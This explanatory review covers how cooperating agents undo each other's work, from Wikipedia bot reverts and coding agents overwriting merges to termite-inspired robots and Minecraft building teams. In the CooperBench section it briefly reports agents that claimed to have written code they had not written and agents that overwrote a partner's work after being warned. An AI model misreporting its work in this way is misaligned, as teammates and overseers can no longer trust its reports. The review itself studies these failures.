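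On English Wikipedia, both bots had reverted the other in 46% of the bot pairs with any reverts between them, compared with 9% for human pairs. Bots typically took about a month to revert back, and some exchanges continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between the same article in different languages. Many editions moved those links to a shared database called Wikidata in 2013, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this had ended the conflict.

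Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven Wikipedia editions up to 2016. They studied individual cases in depth, then classified the rest using the short summaries that accompany edits. About 96% of the reverts were routine link maintenance.

In one case, an editor changed the punctuation in the title of the Wikipedia article on relations between Japan and the United States in 2009, and another editor changed it back later that year. Alternative titles forward readers to the article, so bots had to update them each time. Xqbot did this after the first change and DarknessBot after the second, which restored the original text. DarknessBot's edit looks like a revert in the history, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job. Xqbot's edit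 was correct until the title changed back.

The largest case was Addbot, which reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots to English Wikipedia in March 2013. It was removing old language links that pages no longer needed because the links had moved to Wikidata, and its owner had obtained approval first.

In 93.9% of the reverts, the reverted bot did not revert the other bot back on the same article. This is compatible with the 46% that Tsvetkova and colleagues found, because they counted a pair as reciprocal if each bot had reverted the other anywhere in the edition. Two bots that cleaned up after articles were renamed could therefore count as reciprocal without ever reverting each other on the same page.

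Geiger and Halfaker estimate that real conflicts made up at most 4% of the reverts, and about 0.5% by a stricter count. The real ones are instructive:

- Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two. Mathbot's next daily update put the long form back. This went on for two and a half years.
- CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They made 41 reverts on one page in four days.
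- Editors renamed a category of video games but forgot to update the page that forwarded the new name to the old one. Cydebot moved articles to the new category, and RussBot moved them back.

The first case is a real-life version of two builders who disagree about where a wall starts. In each case, the bots' owners did not disagree about the edits, and people had found and fixed the problem before Geiger and Halfaker came across it.

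The replication should be read with some caution. English bot reverts rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, so much of the replication's data comes from after the original study ended, and the 4% isn't a corrected figure for 2001 to 2010. Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Edit summaries also describe what a bot's owner intended, which may not be what happened. CyberBot II, for example, deleted part of a source under a summary that still described the edit as a rescue. But Geiger and Halfaker checked random samples of the edits and published their data, and link maintenance makes up so much of the total that their main conclusion is probably right.

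A reversal in a log may be a repair rather than a conflict. For a Minecraft team, a researcher could identify repairs by comparing removed blocks with the final blueprint, but if the plan changed during the job, they would need the version in force when the agent removed each block. Repeated reversals of the same block are stronger evidence of conflict than a large total number of reversals, though they can be months apart, as with Mathbot and FrescoBot.

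### How a save erases a teammate's work

Agents that write software together can undo each other's work without deleting anything on purpose. The simplest way is called a lost update. Suppose two agents are working on a file that contains the program for an online shop:

1. Agent *i* reads version 1 of the file.
2. Agent *j* also reads version 1.
3. Agent *i* adds a function that calculates discounts and saves the file as version 2.
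4. Agent *j* corrects a spelling mistake in its copy of version 1 and saves that copy as version 3.

Version 3 has the correct spelling but no discounts. Agent *j* changed one word, but saving replaced the whole file. This is undoing, although agent *j* may never have known that the function existed.

Placing a single block in Minecraft can't do this much damage. The nearest equivalent is a building program that starts by clearing the site.

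Software can prevent a lost update by checking version numbers. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which an agent receives a file's version number when it reads the file and has to give that number when it saves. Agent *j* would give version 1, and the system would reject the save because the file is now at version 2. It would also show *j* what had changed and briefly reserve the file so that *j* could redo its correction without another agent saving first.

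In git, the version control system most programmers use, each agent edits its own copy of the project. Before its changes can enter the shared copy, the agent normally has to merge them with whatever its teammates have added. Git automatically combines edits to separate parts of a file. When two edits overlap, it reports a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what to keep.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

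Git doesn't stop an agent from making the wrong decision at that point. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes a team that had trouble with overwriting in early 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They had no coordinator and couldn't message each other. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder, which kept others from claiming it. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

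This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one enormous task. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one here because, according to Carlini, every agent would hit the same bug, fix it, "and then overwrite each other's changes".

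Carlini doesn't explain why the claims failed to prevent this. An agent can claim only a task it has a name for, and two agents might have described the same bug differently or come across it while working on something else. It is also unclear how much work the agents actually undid, because replacing one correct fix with another leaves the bug fixed and wastes only the duplicated effort.

Carlini solved this by giving the agents different bugs to fix. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the agents' compiler, so each agent saw failures in different files. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux for three types of processor, so the overwriting delayed the project without ruining it.

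A clearer example of undoing came near the end, when agents adding new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini responded with automatic tests and stricter rules to stop changes that broke working code. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent usually knew about existing features only from the code and notes. But a single agent working for two weeks would have had the same problem, and Carlini didn't test one for comparison.

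### Two features, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone and together. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to an existing piece of software. The features are compatible, but building them usually means changing overlapping code. In a team, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the software. The agents can exchange messages but can't see each other's code. A program then merges the copies, and the result has to pass the tests for both features. The table shows how often teams succeeded and how often a single agent did when it built both features.

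| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Splitting the work doesn't fully explain the losses. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three.

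In a small test with more agents, the success rate fell from 68.6% for two to 46.5% for three and 30.0% for four. Extra features may explain part of the fall, as with the longer menus in Minecraft cooking. If features succeeded independently, the 68.6% rate for two would lead us to expect about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the agents also got in each other's way more.

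Messages helped agents avoid merge conflicts but didn't make them more successful. GPT-5 teams succeeded in 28% of tasks with or without messages, after the merging program had tried to repair simple conflicts. The agents used messages mainly to settle who would edit which lines. In one task, two agents that needed to change the same function exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, about where to make their edits. One agent gave a setting the default value "false", but its partner reported it as "true" and neither noticed the difference.

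In another task, an agent finished adding functions for registering text filters, and its partner rewrote a nearby part of the same file, predicting that the merge would combine their changes cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the new functions were gone, and the program crashed as soon as it tried to load them. Of the software cases here, this is the most similar to the missing stone floor.

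A third case is harder to classify. One agent was supposed to rotate photographs to the correct orientation before its partner's code cropped them. The agents agreed on the order, but the merged program never rotated anything. The merge may have dropped the rotation step, or the agent may have said it had written the step when it hadn't. Khatua and colleagues found other agents that claimed to have done work they hadn't. A hole in a Minecraft floor is ambiguous in the same way, but with software a researcher can check the first agent's own copy of the code.

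Some agents overwrote work after a clear warning. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent telling its partner that adding the same section to the file would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's incorrect version of that part and failed its tests.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to agents that had heard about their partner's work but ignored it. Another 32% came from broken promises, and 26% from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. So telling an agent what its teammate has built won't always protect that work, even when the message arrives in time.

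These models are old by now, but at least one newer model has the same problem. In *Relic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on 47 of the tasks. It solved 26 when one agent built both features, 13 when two agents shared the work in the standard way, and 28 when two agents were organised using the Relic method. Reorganising the agents therefore closed the gap without changing the model. Agents working for different users have similar difficulties. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8's success on clashing requests fell from 62% with one agent to 16% with two that didn't know about each other.

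### Code that works until someone merges it

Two pieces of code can also break each other even if neither replaces a line of the other. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that stores prices in a database. Agent A makes the program faster by keeping a copy of each price after the first lookup. It also changes the existing update function to delete the old copy when it updates a price. Agent B, working separately, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database.

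Each change works on its own. Suppose that after the merge, the program looks up a price of 100 and keeps a copy. Somebody then uses B's function to lower the price to 80. The next lookup still returns 100 because B's function didn't delete the copy. Git reports no conflict because the agents edited different lines.

It is hard to say which agent undid the other's work. A bulk update changed the price customers saw in B's copy of the program, but not in the merged program. Yet A didn't act after B or know about B's function. Both agents did sensible work at the same time, and the merge made a needed condition false. Similarly, one builder might lower a ceiling while another builds a staircase for the old height.

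Xia and colleagues counted this kind of failure only if the program passed its tests with each agent's change alone and failed with both. Their first attempt gave many false alarms, partly because they had checked each change against only its own tests but the combination against both sets. A change that was faulty from the start could then look as if the merge had broken it. As with the Wikipedia bots, most of the apparent damage disappeared on closer inspection. Of 834 runs on real pairs of changes to Django, a popular tool for building websites, only one showed interference.

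That low figure may be a poor guide to how often agents working in parallel undo each other's work. The tasks came from changes that Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted, so the developers had probably resolved any clashes.

Xia and colleagues therefore also constructed tasks in which a clash was likely. In one, an agent wrote a function for cleaning up phone numbers that relied on an existing Django function, while a scripted change renamed that existing function. Across 12 Django functions and three types of change, 105 of 108 runs failed after the merge. When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. Xia and colleagues say these rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice, and it would be wrong to average them with the one in 834.

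Messages were much more useful here than in CooperBench, probably because they accurately described a finished change, whereas the agents in CooperBench had to decide for themselves what to say about work they were still doing. A real teammate can't always send such a message, because it may not have chosen the new name yet.

### Why a lost wall costs more

When agent *j* erased the discount function, version 2 of the file still contained it. A programmer with a version history can copy the function back in a minute or so, whether it took an hour or a week to write. A wall has no earlier version to copy, so somebody has to fetch the material and put every piece back, which takes more work the greater the damage. Demolition can also ruin the material.

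A version history also makes undoing easier to study. Git records who added and removed each line, which is most of what a researcher needs to calculate the undone share. The researcher would still have to judge which of the removed lines the team needed.

But a history helps only if someone notices the loss. No one noticed the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot for more than two years. Delay also makes recovery harder, because restoring an old version of a whole file erases the good changes made since.

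*CoAgent* (2026) lists three common ways to keep software agents from damaging each other's work: running one agent at a time, deciding in advance which parts each agent may change, and giving each agent its own copy to merge later. Builders can use the first two, but not the third, because they can't merge separately built houses into one.

Private copies, though, hide clashes until the merge. On a shared building site, the agent with the staircase sees the lowered ceiling as soon as it arrives. Taking down a wall is also slow and visible, so a teammate has some chance to object. An agent can overwrite a file instantly, and its teammates may not notice the lost lines.

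Locks also work differently for files and physical structures. A file system can reject a change, but marking a wall as finished won't stop a robot unless its software checks for the mark. Minecraft is somewhere in between. Its blocks take time and material to replace, but every digging command passes through software that could block it, and whoever runs the game could restore a saved copy of the world.

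## How do construction robots build together without tearing down each other's work?

One way to keep robots from tearing down each other's work is to never let them remove anything. TERMES, a team of small climbing robots developed at Harvard University and inspired by termites, works this way. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes how a user supplies the shape of a building and any number of robots then build it, with no leader or communication about who does what.

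Banning removal doesn't by itself stop robots from undoing each other's work. TERMES robots can climb or descend only one brick at a time, so adding a brick can block a route the team needs between stacks. If two neighbouring stacks should both end up three bricks high, and one reaches three while the other is still at one, no robot can cross between them. The robots also can't force a brick into a gap between two others, so a correct brick placed too early can leave a permanent hole.

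### One-way paths

Before construction begins, a program called a compiler turns the building's design into an overhead map of the site. The map gives the final height of the stack of bricks at each position and an arrow between every pair of neighbouring positions. Robots climb on at a starting brick, called the seed, follow the arrows, and leave at the edge of the building. The arrows may not form a loop, and every position has to lie on a route where the final height never changes by more than one brick per step.

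The map doesn't assign bricks to robots or fix a schedule. Each robot fetches a brick, walks along the arrows, and checks three things at every position:

1. The stack is below its final height.
2. Every neighbour with an arrow pointing here is taller than this stack or already finished.
3. Every neighbour that an arrow from here points to is exactly as tall as this stack. (The robot ignores neighbours whose final height differs by more than one, since no robot will step between those two stacks.)

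If all three hold, the robot moves one position forward and puts its brick on the stack it has just left. Otherwise it keeps walking.

### Seven bricks on a small grid

Here is an invented building on a three-by-two grid, with the final height of each stack. All arrows point right or down.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Seed: 1 | A: 2 | B: 1 |
| Bottom row | C: 1 | D: 2 | E: 1 |

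The seed is already there, so seven bricks remain to be placed. The first robot walks to A, which passes the checks because the seed is taller and B and D are also empty. It steps forward and puts a brick on A. A second robot can't add another brick at A because B and D are still at ground level, so it walks on to B and places its brick there.

The checks produce the following requirements:

| Brick | What has to be in place first |
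|---|---|
| First at A | Nothing |
| C | Nothing |
| B | First brick at A |
| First at D | First brick at A, and C |
| E | B, and first brick at D |
| Second at A | B, and first brick at D |
| Second at D | Second brick at A, and E |

Robots can place seven bricks, two of them at A and two at D, in 1,260 different orders, but the checks allow ten. If a robot put both bricks on A first, it would create a two-brick drop to B and D.

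In the three-block puzzle, an agent made the same kind of mistake by putting A onto B too early. Like promotion, the height checks delay the harmful step, but no robot needs to know the whole plan.

### What the proof covers

Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete the building. The robots never reach a point where every unfinished stack is blocked, which is the least obvious part of the proof.

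A neighbour can block a stack only if it is further along the arrows and lower than the stack, or further back, equally tall and unfinished. If we go from a blocked stack to the neighbour that blocks it, then to whatever blocks that one, and so on, the height never rises, and it stays the same only when we move backwards along an arrow. Since the arrows don't form loops, we must eventually reach an unfinished stack that nothing blocks.

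The robots also keep far enough apart that no two check or change the same neighbourhood at once, so the heights a robot has just read are still correct when it places its brick. When a Minecraft agent spends a minute writing a program, the blocks it observed may have changed by the time the program runs.

The guarantee applies only to buildings for which the compiler can find a map. Every brick must rest on a stack or the ground, which rules out roofs and overhangs, and robots must be able to reach every stack in the finished building by single-brick steps. Finding a map takes exponential time in the worst case, though Werfel and colleagues expect it to be much faster for typical buildings.

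### Reading the structure

TERMES robots coordinate through stigmergy, which means that each robot responds to changes the others have made to their surroundings. The Wyss Institute's *robotic construction crew needs no foreman* describes stigmergy as a kind of implicit communication that termites use. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents TERMES as an example of agents coordinating without explicitly exchanging plans.

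TERMES robots all follow the same map and rules, so each one can infer from a few nearby heights where more distant bricks must already be. A Minecraft agent that sees a stack of stone can't work out why a teammate put it there.

The robots can also use bricks as signs. In one variant, simulated robots build a main path with side paths of random length. A robot can end a side path by stacking a second brick on it, and later robots that find this brick don't extend the path. *Construction by robot swarms using extended stigmergy* (Werfel, Bar-Yam and Nagpal, 2005) describes an earlier system in which the blocks themselves had a limited ability to communicate.

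Stigmergy also lets the team tolerate some outside interference. A robot doesn't remember what it or anyone else has built, so if a person removes a brick in a way consistent with the building rules, the robots fill the gap when they next pass it.

### What the physical robots built

The Harvard team had three robots and 48 foam bricks. In one recording, the robots added nine bricks to a partly built castle in 23 minutes. In another, they placed 16 bricks on a branching structure in 31 minutes. They made no errors in either recording. National Geographic's *Inspired by Swarming Termites, Robots Can Build Without Supervision* describes a demonstration in which three robots assembled a staircase four blocks high. The larger buildings, including a tower built by 20 robots, exist only in simulation.

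A longer test went less smoothly. One robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, and three of its 30 attempts to attach a brick failed. People corrected minor errors by hand and had to reset the robot six times, twice after it mistook a brick for the end of the structure.

The proof assumes that such errors don't happen. If a robot misreads a height and puts a brick in the wrong place, its teammates can't remove it, so a ban on removal prevents repairs as well as damage. Werfel and colleagues say that a full-scale system would need better sensing and more physical abilities to deal with misaligned bricks and broken-down robots.

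### Towers need ramps

A ban on removing bricks also rules out some ordinary buildings. To place the top brick of a free-standing tower *n* bricks high, a robot needs a ramp that reaches height *n* − 1, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bricks. The ramp takes six bricks for a tower of four and 45 for a tower of ten. If the robots can't remove the ramp, they have to leave it standing or give up on the tower.

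Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011), in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, proposed a way to remove scaffolding. The compiler produces one path that covers both the building and a two-lane staircase, and another that covers only the staircase. Robots build everything on the first path, then switch to the second and remove the staircase layer by layer from the top.

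Robots infer from the structure when to switch from building to dismantling. A robot that reaches the end of the full path still holding its brick infers that the building is complete, because it would have placed the brick at the first position that allowed it. A robot that reaches the point where the tower and staircase paths separate and finds a cliff too high to climb infers that others have started dismantling. Ten simulated robots built and cleared a tower this way.

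The tower is safe because the removal path doesn't include it, but the robots must correctly judge when to start removing the staircase. If a faulty sensor signaled a cliff too early, a robot could take away steps that its teammates still needed.

### The collective construction problem

Later researchers turned this kind of job into a standard planning problem, called multi-agent collective construction. Lam, Stuckey and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Approaches to the Multi-agent Collective Construction Problem*, define it on a three-dimensional grid that starts empty. The target gives a height for every position, and supplies of blocks outside the grid are unlimited. In each timestep, a robot on the grid can do one of the following:

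- move to a neighbouring position at most one block higher or lower;
- put down the block it is carrying on a neighbouring stack level with itself;
- pick up the top block of a neighbouring stack if that block is level with itself and its hands are free;
- wait.

Robots must not collide, and by the end they must all have left and every stack must be at exactly its target height. Any remaining scaffolding therefore counts as failure.

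In Lam and colleagues' smallest example, a robot puts down a ramp block in timestep 8, climbs it in timestep 11 and removes it in timestep 14. The team needs the block from step 8 to step 11, and this dependence is a causal link. Removing the block at step 10 would undo useful work, but its removal at step 14 is part of the construction process.

### Agents that learned to build

Agents can learn to solve this problem by trial and error, as Sartoretti, Wu and colleagues showed in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Decentralized Collective Construction* (2019). They trained four simulated agents for almost nine days on a 10 by 10 by 4 grid. Each agent used a copy of the same neural network and could see the whole site, the target and its teammates' positions. The table shows the rewards, where *n* is the level of the block. Agents also lost 0.02 points for every action.

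| Action | While building | During clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Place a block that belongs to the target | +*n*² | +*n*² |
| Pick up a block that belongs to the target | −*n*² | −*n*² |
| Place any other block | 0 | −1 |
| Pick up any other block | 0 | +1 |

These rewards discourage agents from taking blocks from a teammate's wall. An agent loses one point for picking up a correct ground-level block, the same as for walking 50 steps. The supplies are in the corners of the grid, and an agent is never more than eight steps from the nearest one. A farsighted agent would therefore fetch a new block.

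The scaffolding has much less protection. Until the building is complete, an agent receives no penalty for taking apart a ramp that a teammate is about to climb, and it is worse off only if it needed the ramp itself.

Sartoretti and colleagues tested the agents on six structures of 12 to 56 blocks. For each structure and team size, they ran 100 trials from an empty site and 100 from a site with blocks already on it. On four structures, agents completed the building more often as the team grew, in up to nearly 90% of trials. Adding agents beyond about eight brought no further benefit. Agents typically removed 60% to 75% of the scaffolding from completed buildings, but they finished both the building and the clean-up in only 2% to 3% of trials.

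The other two structures were a pyramid and a cube. On the pyramid, agents rushed to the upper levels, which earned higher rewards, and left holes in the base that they couldn't fill later. On the cube, they had trouble building scaffolding along all the faces, and Sartoretti and colleagues write that they "sometimes seem to take adversarial action with respect to one another". The unprotected ramps might explain this, but the researchers didn't count how often agents removed scaffolding that others needed.

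Lack of information can't have caused the agents to undo each other's work, because they saw everything. They also all followed the same rules. TERMES robots share one set of rules too, and see far less of the site, but their designers had proved that the rules work when several robots follow them at once. These agents had only learned rules that usually earned points.

### Plans that include the demolition

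A central planner can decide in advance which removals are safe. Lam and colleagues described the job with yes-or-no variables, such as whether a robot at a given position picks up a neighbouring block at a given time. Constraints link the robots' actions and positions to the stacks of blocks. For example, a stack loses a block exactly when a robot picks one up, and a robot can stand only at the height of the stack beneath it. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, minimizing first the number of timesteps and then the number of actions.

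This method doesn't need a list of protected blocks, because a valid plan can't end with a robot stranded or a block missing. A robot may remove a block that belongs to the finished building, as long as it or another robot later replaces the block. If a teammate had placed the block, removing it would count as undoing that teammate's work, but the removal could still be part of the fastest plan.

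Lam and colleagues found provably optimal plans for all six structures that Sartoretti and colleagues had used. The plans took 11 to 17 timesteps and used 27 to 44 robots. Computing them took between three seconds and 5.7 days. The method could not plan buildings taller than five blocks because their ramps take so many timesteps to build.

Faster planners start with the finished building and plan how to take it apart. Rameš and Surynek (2024), in *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction*, point out that every action in this problem has an opposite. Picking up reverses putting down, and leaving reverses entering. A valid demolition plan can therefore be reversed to give a construction plan.

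*Multi-agent Collective Construction using 3D Decomposition* (Srinivasan, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also uses this idea. Its planner divides the building into parts, finds an order in which robots could safely remove them, and reverses that order for construction. When it checks whether robots can reach the next part, it rules out any route that requires taking blocks from parts already built. This is stricter than Lam and colleagues' approach but much looser than a ban on all removal, since the robots still build and clear their own ramps.

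The table compares the plans for the cube, which has 27 blocks.

| Planner | Timesteps | Actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | 17 | 429 | 5.5 hours |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, one part at a time | 113 | 204 | 31 seconds |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, parts in parallel | 75 | 263 | 13 minutes |
| Rameš and Surynek | 74 | 419 | 0.4 seconds |

The planners used different numbers of robots, so comparing their timesteps isn't entirely fair. But the fastest plan needed about twice as many actions as the plan with the fewest, so it may make sense for a team to do more work in total when it needs to finish quickly.

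Rameš and Surynek also proved that deciding whether robots can build a given structure is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from cramped sites, where a ramp may have to wind through all the free space. Their planner gives up some height and uses reversible ramps, which the robots have to keep taking apart in order to climb. A robot climbs a side ramp, takes it apart and rebuilds it facing the other way, so that it can continue upwards from the top.

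This method produced a plan for 24 robots to build a single-storey house of 76 by 44 by 58 blocks in about 208 million timesteps. TERMES robots took roughly 17 seconds to travel the length of one brick. If each timestep took that long, the house would take more than a century to build. The total number of actions also implies that only two or three robots would be working at a typical moment.

### What these methods require

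All of these methods need a known target. A compiler can't draw arrows for a garden if the agents are still discussing its design. The TERMES variant with random side paths relaxes this requirement a little, but its designers still fixed in advance which choices the robots could make and how the robots would record those choices in bricks.

Central plans also depend on reliable sensing and timing. Suppose one robot is due to cross a ramp at step 11 and another is due to remove it at step 14. If the first robot is late and the second keeps to the schedule, the second will remove a ramp that the first still needs. Such delays are likely, since TERMES robots took 40 seconds on average to pick up a brick, with a standard deviation of 47 seconds. *Action Duration Generalization for Exact Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (2023) extends exact planning to actions of different lengths, but the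 second robot would still need to check that the first had crossed.

Every robot also has to follow the shared map or plan. A TERMES robot with a different map could put a brick where it blocks the others, and a central plan fails if a robot ignores its part. The robots can have different abilities, however. In *Skill Sequence Planning for Collaborative Multi-Robot Construction* (2026), a central controller directs two simulated robots with different skills as they handle and nail the parts of a wooden frame, and a person approves the steps. The robots take turns, and the controller gets the parts' dependency order from the building model. This avoids most opportunities for interference but gives up the speed that a second robot could provide.

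## Which ways of organising language-model agents protect finished work?

Nobody has directly measured how well different ways of organising language-model agents protect finished work. Several research groups have organised teams of these agents in Minecraft, but they report how much of a building the teams complete or how long they take, not how many correct blocks the agents remove. Still, each method rules out some of the ways agents can undo each other's work and allows others, so we can work out what it should prevent and check whether the results fit.

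### Separate regions

If one agent works only on the left half of a building and another only on the right half, neither should remove the other's blocks, no matter what it forgets or misunderstands.

*CraftUtopia* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that works this way, starting from a single picture. A designer agent turns the picture into a three-dimensional model and then into a blueprint. A project manager splits the blueprint into regions that don't overlap, and foremen plan the work in those regions for their workers. When a foreman notices its workers repeating a routine, it reports this to the manager, which turns the routine into a program that every foreman can use.

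Giving each agent a separate region would limit the damage from a program that starts by clearing the site. Suppose two agents are each building half of a floor of 10 by 10 blocks, and the first has finished. If the second clears the whole floor, it removes the first agent's 50 blocks. If it clears only its own half, it removes none of them, or one row of ten if it miscounts and shifts its half by one block towards its teammate's.

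But builders also have to walk and collect materials, so a worker might dig through a neighbour's wall to reach its own region, or take stone from the wall because it is the nearest. Fu and colleagues don't describe any check that stops a worker from digging outside its region. Workers with the same foreman may also share a region, and then only the foreman's plan keeps them apart.

### CraftUtopia and MINDcraft

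Fu and colleagues ran CraftUtopia on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it build the Egyptian pyramids and two Chinese landmarks, the Temple of Heaven and the National Centre for the Performing Arts. CraftUtopia completed all three in each of five trials. MINDcraft, which received full blueprints, never completed either Chinese landmark and completed the pyramids in two of five trials. With three or six workers, it did not complete any of the structures.

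CraftUtopia, in contrast, got faster with more workers. Six workers built the performing arts centre 3.9 times as fast as one worker and 1.5 times as fast as three. Three were therefore about 2.6 times as fast as one, so the later workers added less speed than the earlier ones.

Fu and colleagues don't claim that MINDcraft's workers tore down each other's pyramids, and their results give little support for the idea. MINDcraft's two successes seem to come from trials with one worker. If so, it failed most of the time even without a teammate to undo its work. The drop from two successes to none could also be partly luck. If MINDcraft's true success rate on the pyramids were 20%, it would fail five trials in a row about a third of the time.

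The comparison comes from a three-page demonstration paper, which doesn't define a successful build or state which model MINDcraft ran on. CraftUtopia also differs from MINDcraft in several ways, including its hierarchy, separate regions and shared programs. Fu and colleagues didn't test it with any of these removed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the regions mattered.

Some of the workers' behaviour would help to protect finished work. They started using scaffolding without being told to, and removed it only when they no longer needed it. Towards the end of a build, some workers stayed out of the way.

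### Subtasks in the right order

Agents can also damage each other's work by doing the right tasks in the wrong order. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *VillagerAgent* with a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one subtask to another means that the first must be finished before the second can start. The arrows never form a loop.

A coordinator running on a language model builds the graph in rounds:

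1. It lists new subtasks, at most one per agent, and notes which depend on others.
2. A program finds the subtasks whose prerequisites are all complete.
3. The coordinator assigns these subtasks, and the agents start on them at the same time.
4. Each agent stops when it has finished, or after six steps or 120 seconds, and reports what happened.
5. The coordinator uses the reports to plan the next round.

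An arrow from "clear the site" to "lay the floor" prevents an agent from clearing away a finished floor, an ordering known in planning as demotion. VillagerAgent also has commands for building and dismantling dirt ladders. An arrow from "finish the roof" to "dismantle the ladder" would keep the ladder in place until the roof is done, which is known as promotion.

The protection depends on the coordinator including the right arrows. If it lists no prerequisites for a subtask, the program copies those of the previous subtask on the list. Suppose the coordinator writes this list:

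1. Fetch stone.
2. Lay the floor (requires 1).
3. Clear the site (no prerequisites given).

The third subtask inherits the second's prerequisite, so both become available when the stone arrives. One agent could then lay the floor while another clears it away. The program wouldn't catch this ordering mistake, though a sensible coordinator wouldn't make it.

An arrow is also weaker than a causal link. An arrow from "lay the floor" to "build the walls" means that the floor must be laid first, but doesn't require it to stay in place until the task ends. An agent that digs up the floor for stone while building the walls has still followed the graph.

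With GPT-4, teams of two agents placed 36% of the blueprint's blocks correctly on average, and teams of three placed 52%. Dong and colleagues compared VillagerAgent with another system, AgentVerse, only on cooking, where VillagerAgent completed 74% of the task and AgentVerse completed 30%. The results therefore don't show how much the graph helped with construction.

Larger teams did worse even with the graph. Dong and colleagues tested different team sizes on two blueprints, with six runs each. Going from four agents to eight reduced completion from 100% to 67% on the simpler blueprint and from 47% to 30% on the harder one. They attribute this to competition for resources and the difficulty of managing so many agents.

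### Arrows that shouldn't be there

A language model can also add arrows that the task doesn't require, which makes agents wait for no reason. Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CausalMACE*, tried to find these by changing the rules of the game. Their planner first draws a graph for the whole job, using a list of Minecraft's rules. For each arrow, it then reverses one rule at a time and asks the model again whether the dependency exists:

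effect of a rule = average answer under the real rules − average answer with that rule reversed

An answer counts as 1 if the model includes the arrow and 0 if it doesn't. The planner averages the effects of all the rules and deletes the arrow if the result is zero.

For example, one rule is that an agent must have a block before placing it. If the planner reverses this rule, the model should no longer answer that the team must collect stone before laying a stone floor. If there are ten rules and only this one changes the answer, the average effect is 0.1 and the planner keeps the arrow. But if the model answers under every set of rules that the carpet must come before the windows, that arrow probably reflects a bias in the model, and the planner deletes it.

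The planner then identifies paths through the graph, each a sequence of subtasks, and gives every agent a path. To keep agents from crowding together, it calculates a "busy rate" for each path:

busy rate = sum of 1/*d* over the agents on the path

Here *d* is the number of subtasks between an agent's current position and the start of the path. A path with one agent at distance 1 and another at distance 4 has a busy rate of 1.25, while a path with two agents at distance 4 has a rate of 0.5. The next free agent takes the second path, where its teammates are further ahead.

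Chai and colleagues tested these parts separately on construction tasks, always with six agents.

| Graph | Rule check | Busy rate | Blueprint completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 52.7 |
| No | No | Yes | 57.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 57.9 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60.6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 72.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 76.0 |

This is the best evidence that organisation helps language-model agents build, because it comes from switching the parts on and off within one system. The graph alone added only three to five percentage points, and the rule check added about 15 more.

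This result is surprising if the graph mainly helps by protecting finished work, because the rule check only deletes arrows, which lets agents do subtasks in more orders than before. The check could prevent undoing if it deleted an arrow that pointed the wrong way, such as one that made agents lay the floor before clearing the site. Otherwise, the gain more likely came from agents no longer waiting for subtasks they didn't need or following paths that made no sense.

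CausalMACE also kept improving with team size, from 57% with two agents to 65% with three and 76% with six. Its lead over VillagerAgent is harder to interpret because Chai and colleagues used GPT-4o, while the VillagerAgent scores in their comparison are identical to those Dong and colleagues had published for an older version of GPT-4.

### Stopping an agent halfway

A correct plan can go wrong when the building changes during an action. In Li and colleagues' system, each agent therefore keeps planning while it acts. Its planner repeatedly queries the language model for the next action and a decision on whether to interrupt the current one. The planner puts the next action in a buffer that holds only one, so a newer action replaces an older one. The actor takes the action from the buffer when it finishes its current one, or immediately if the model's output calls for an interruption.

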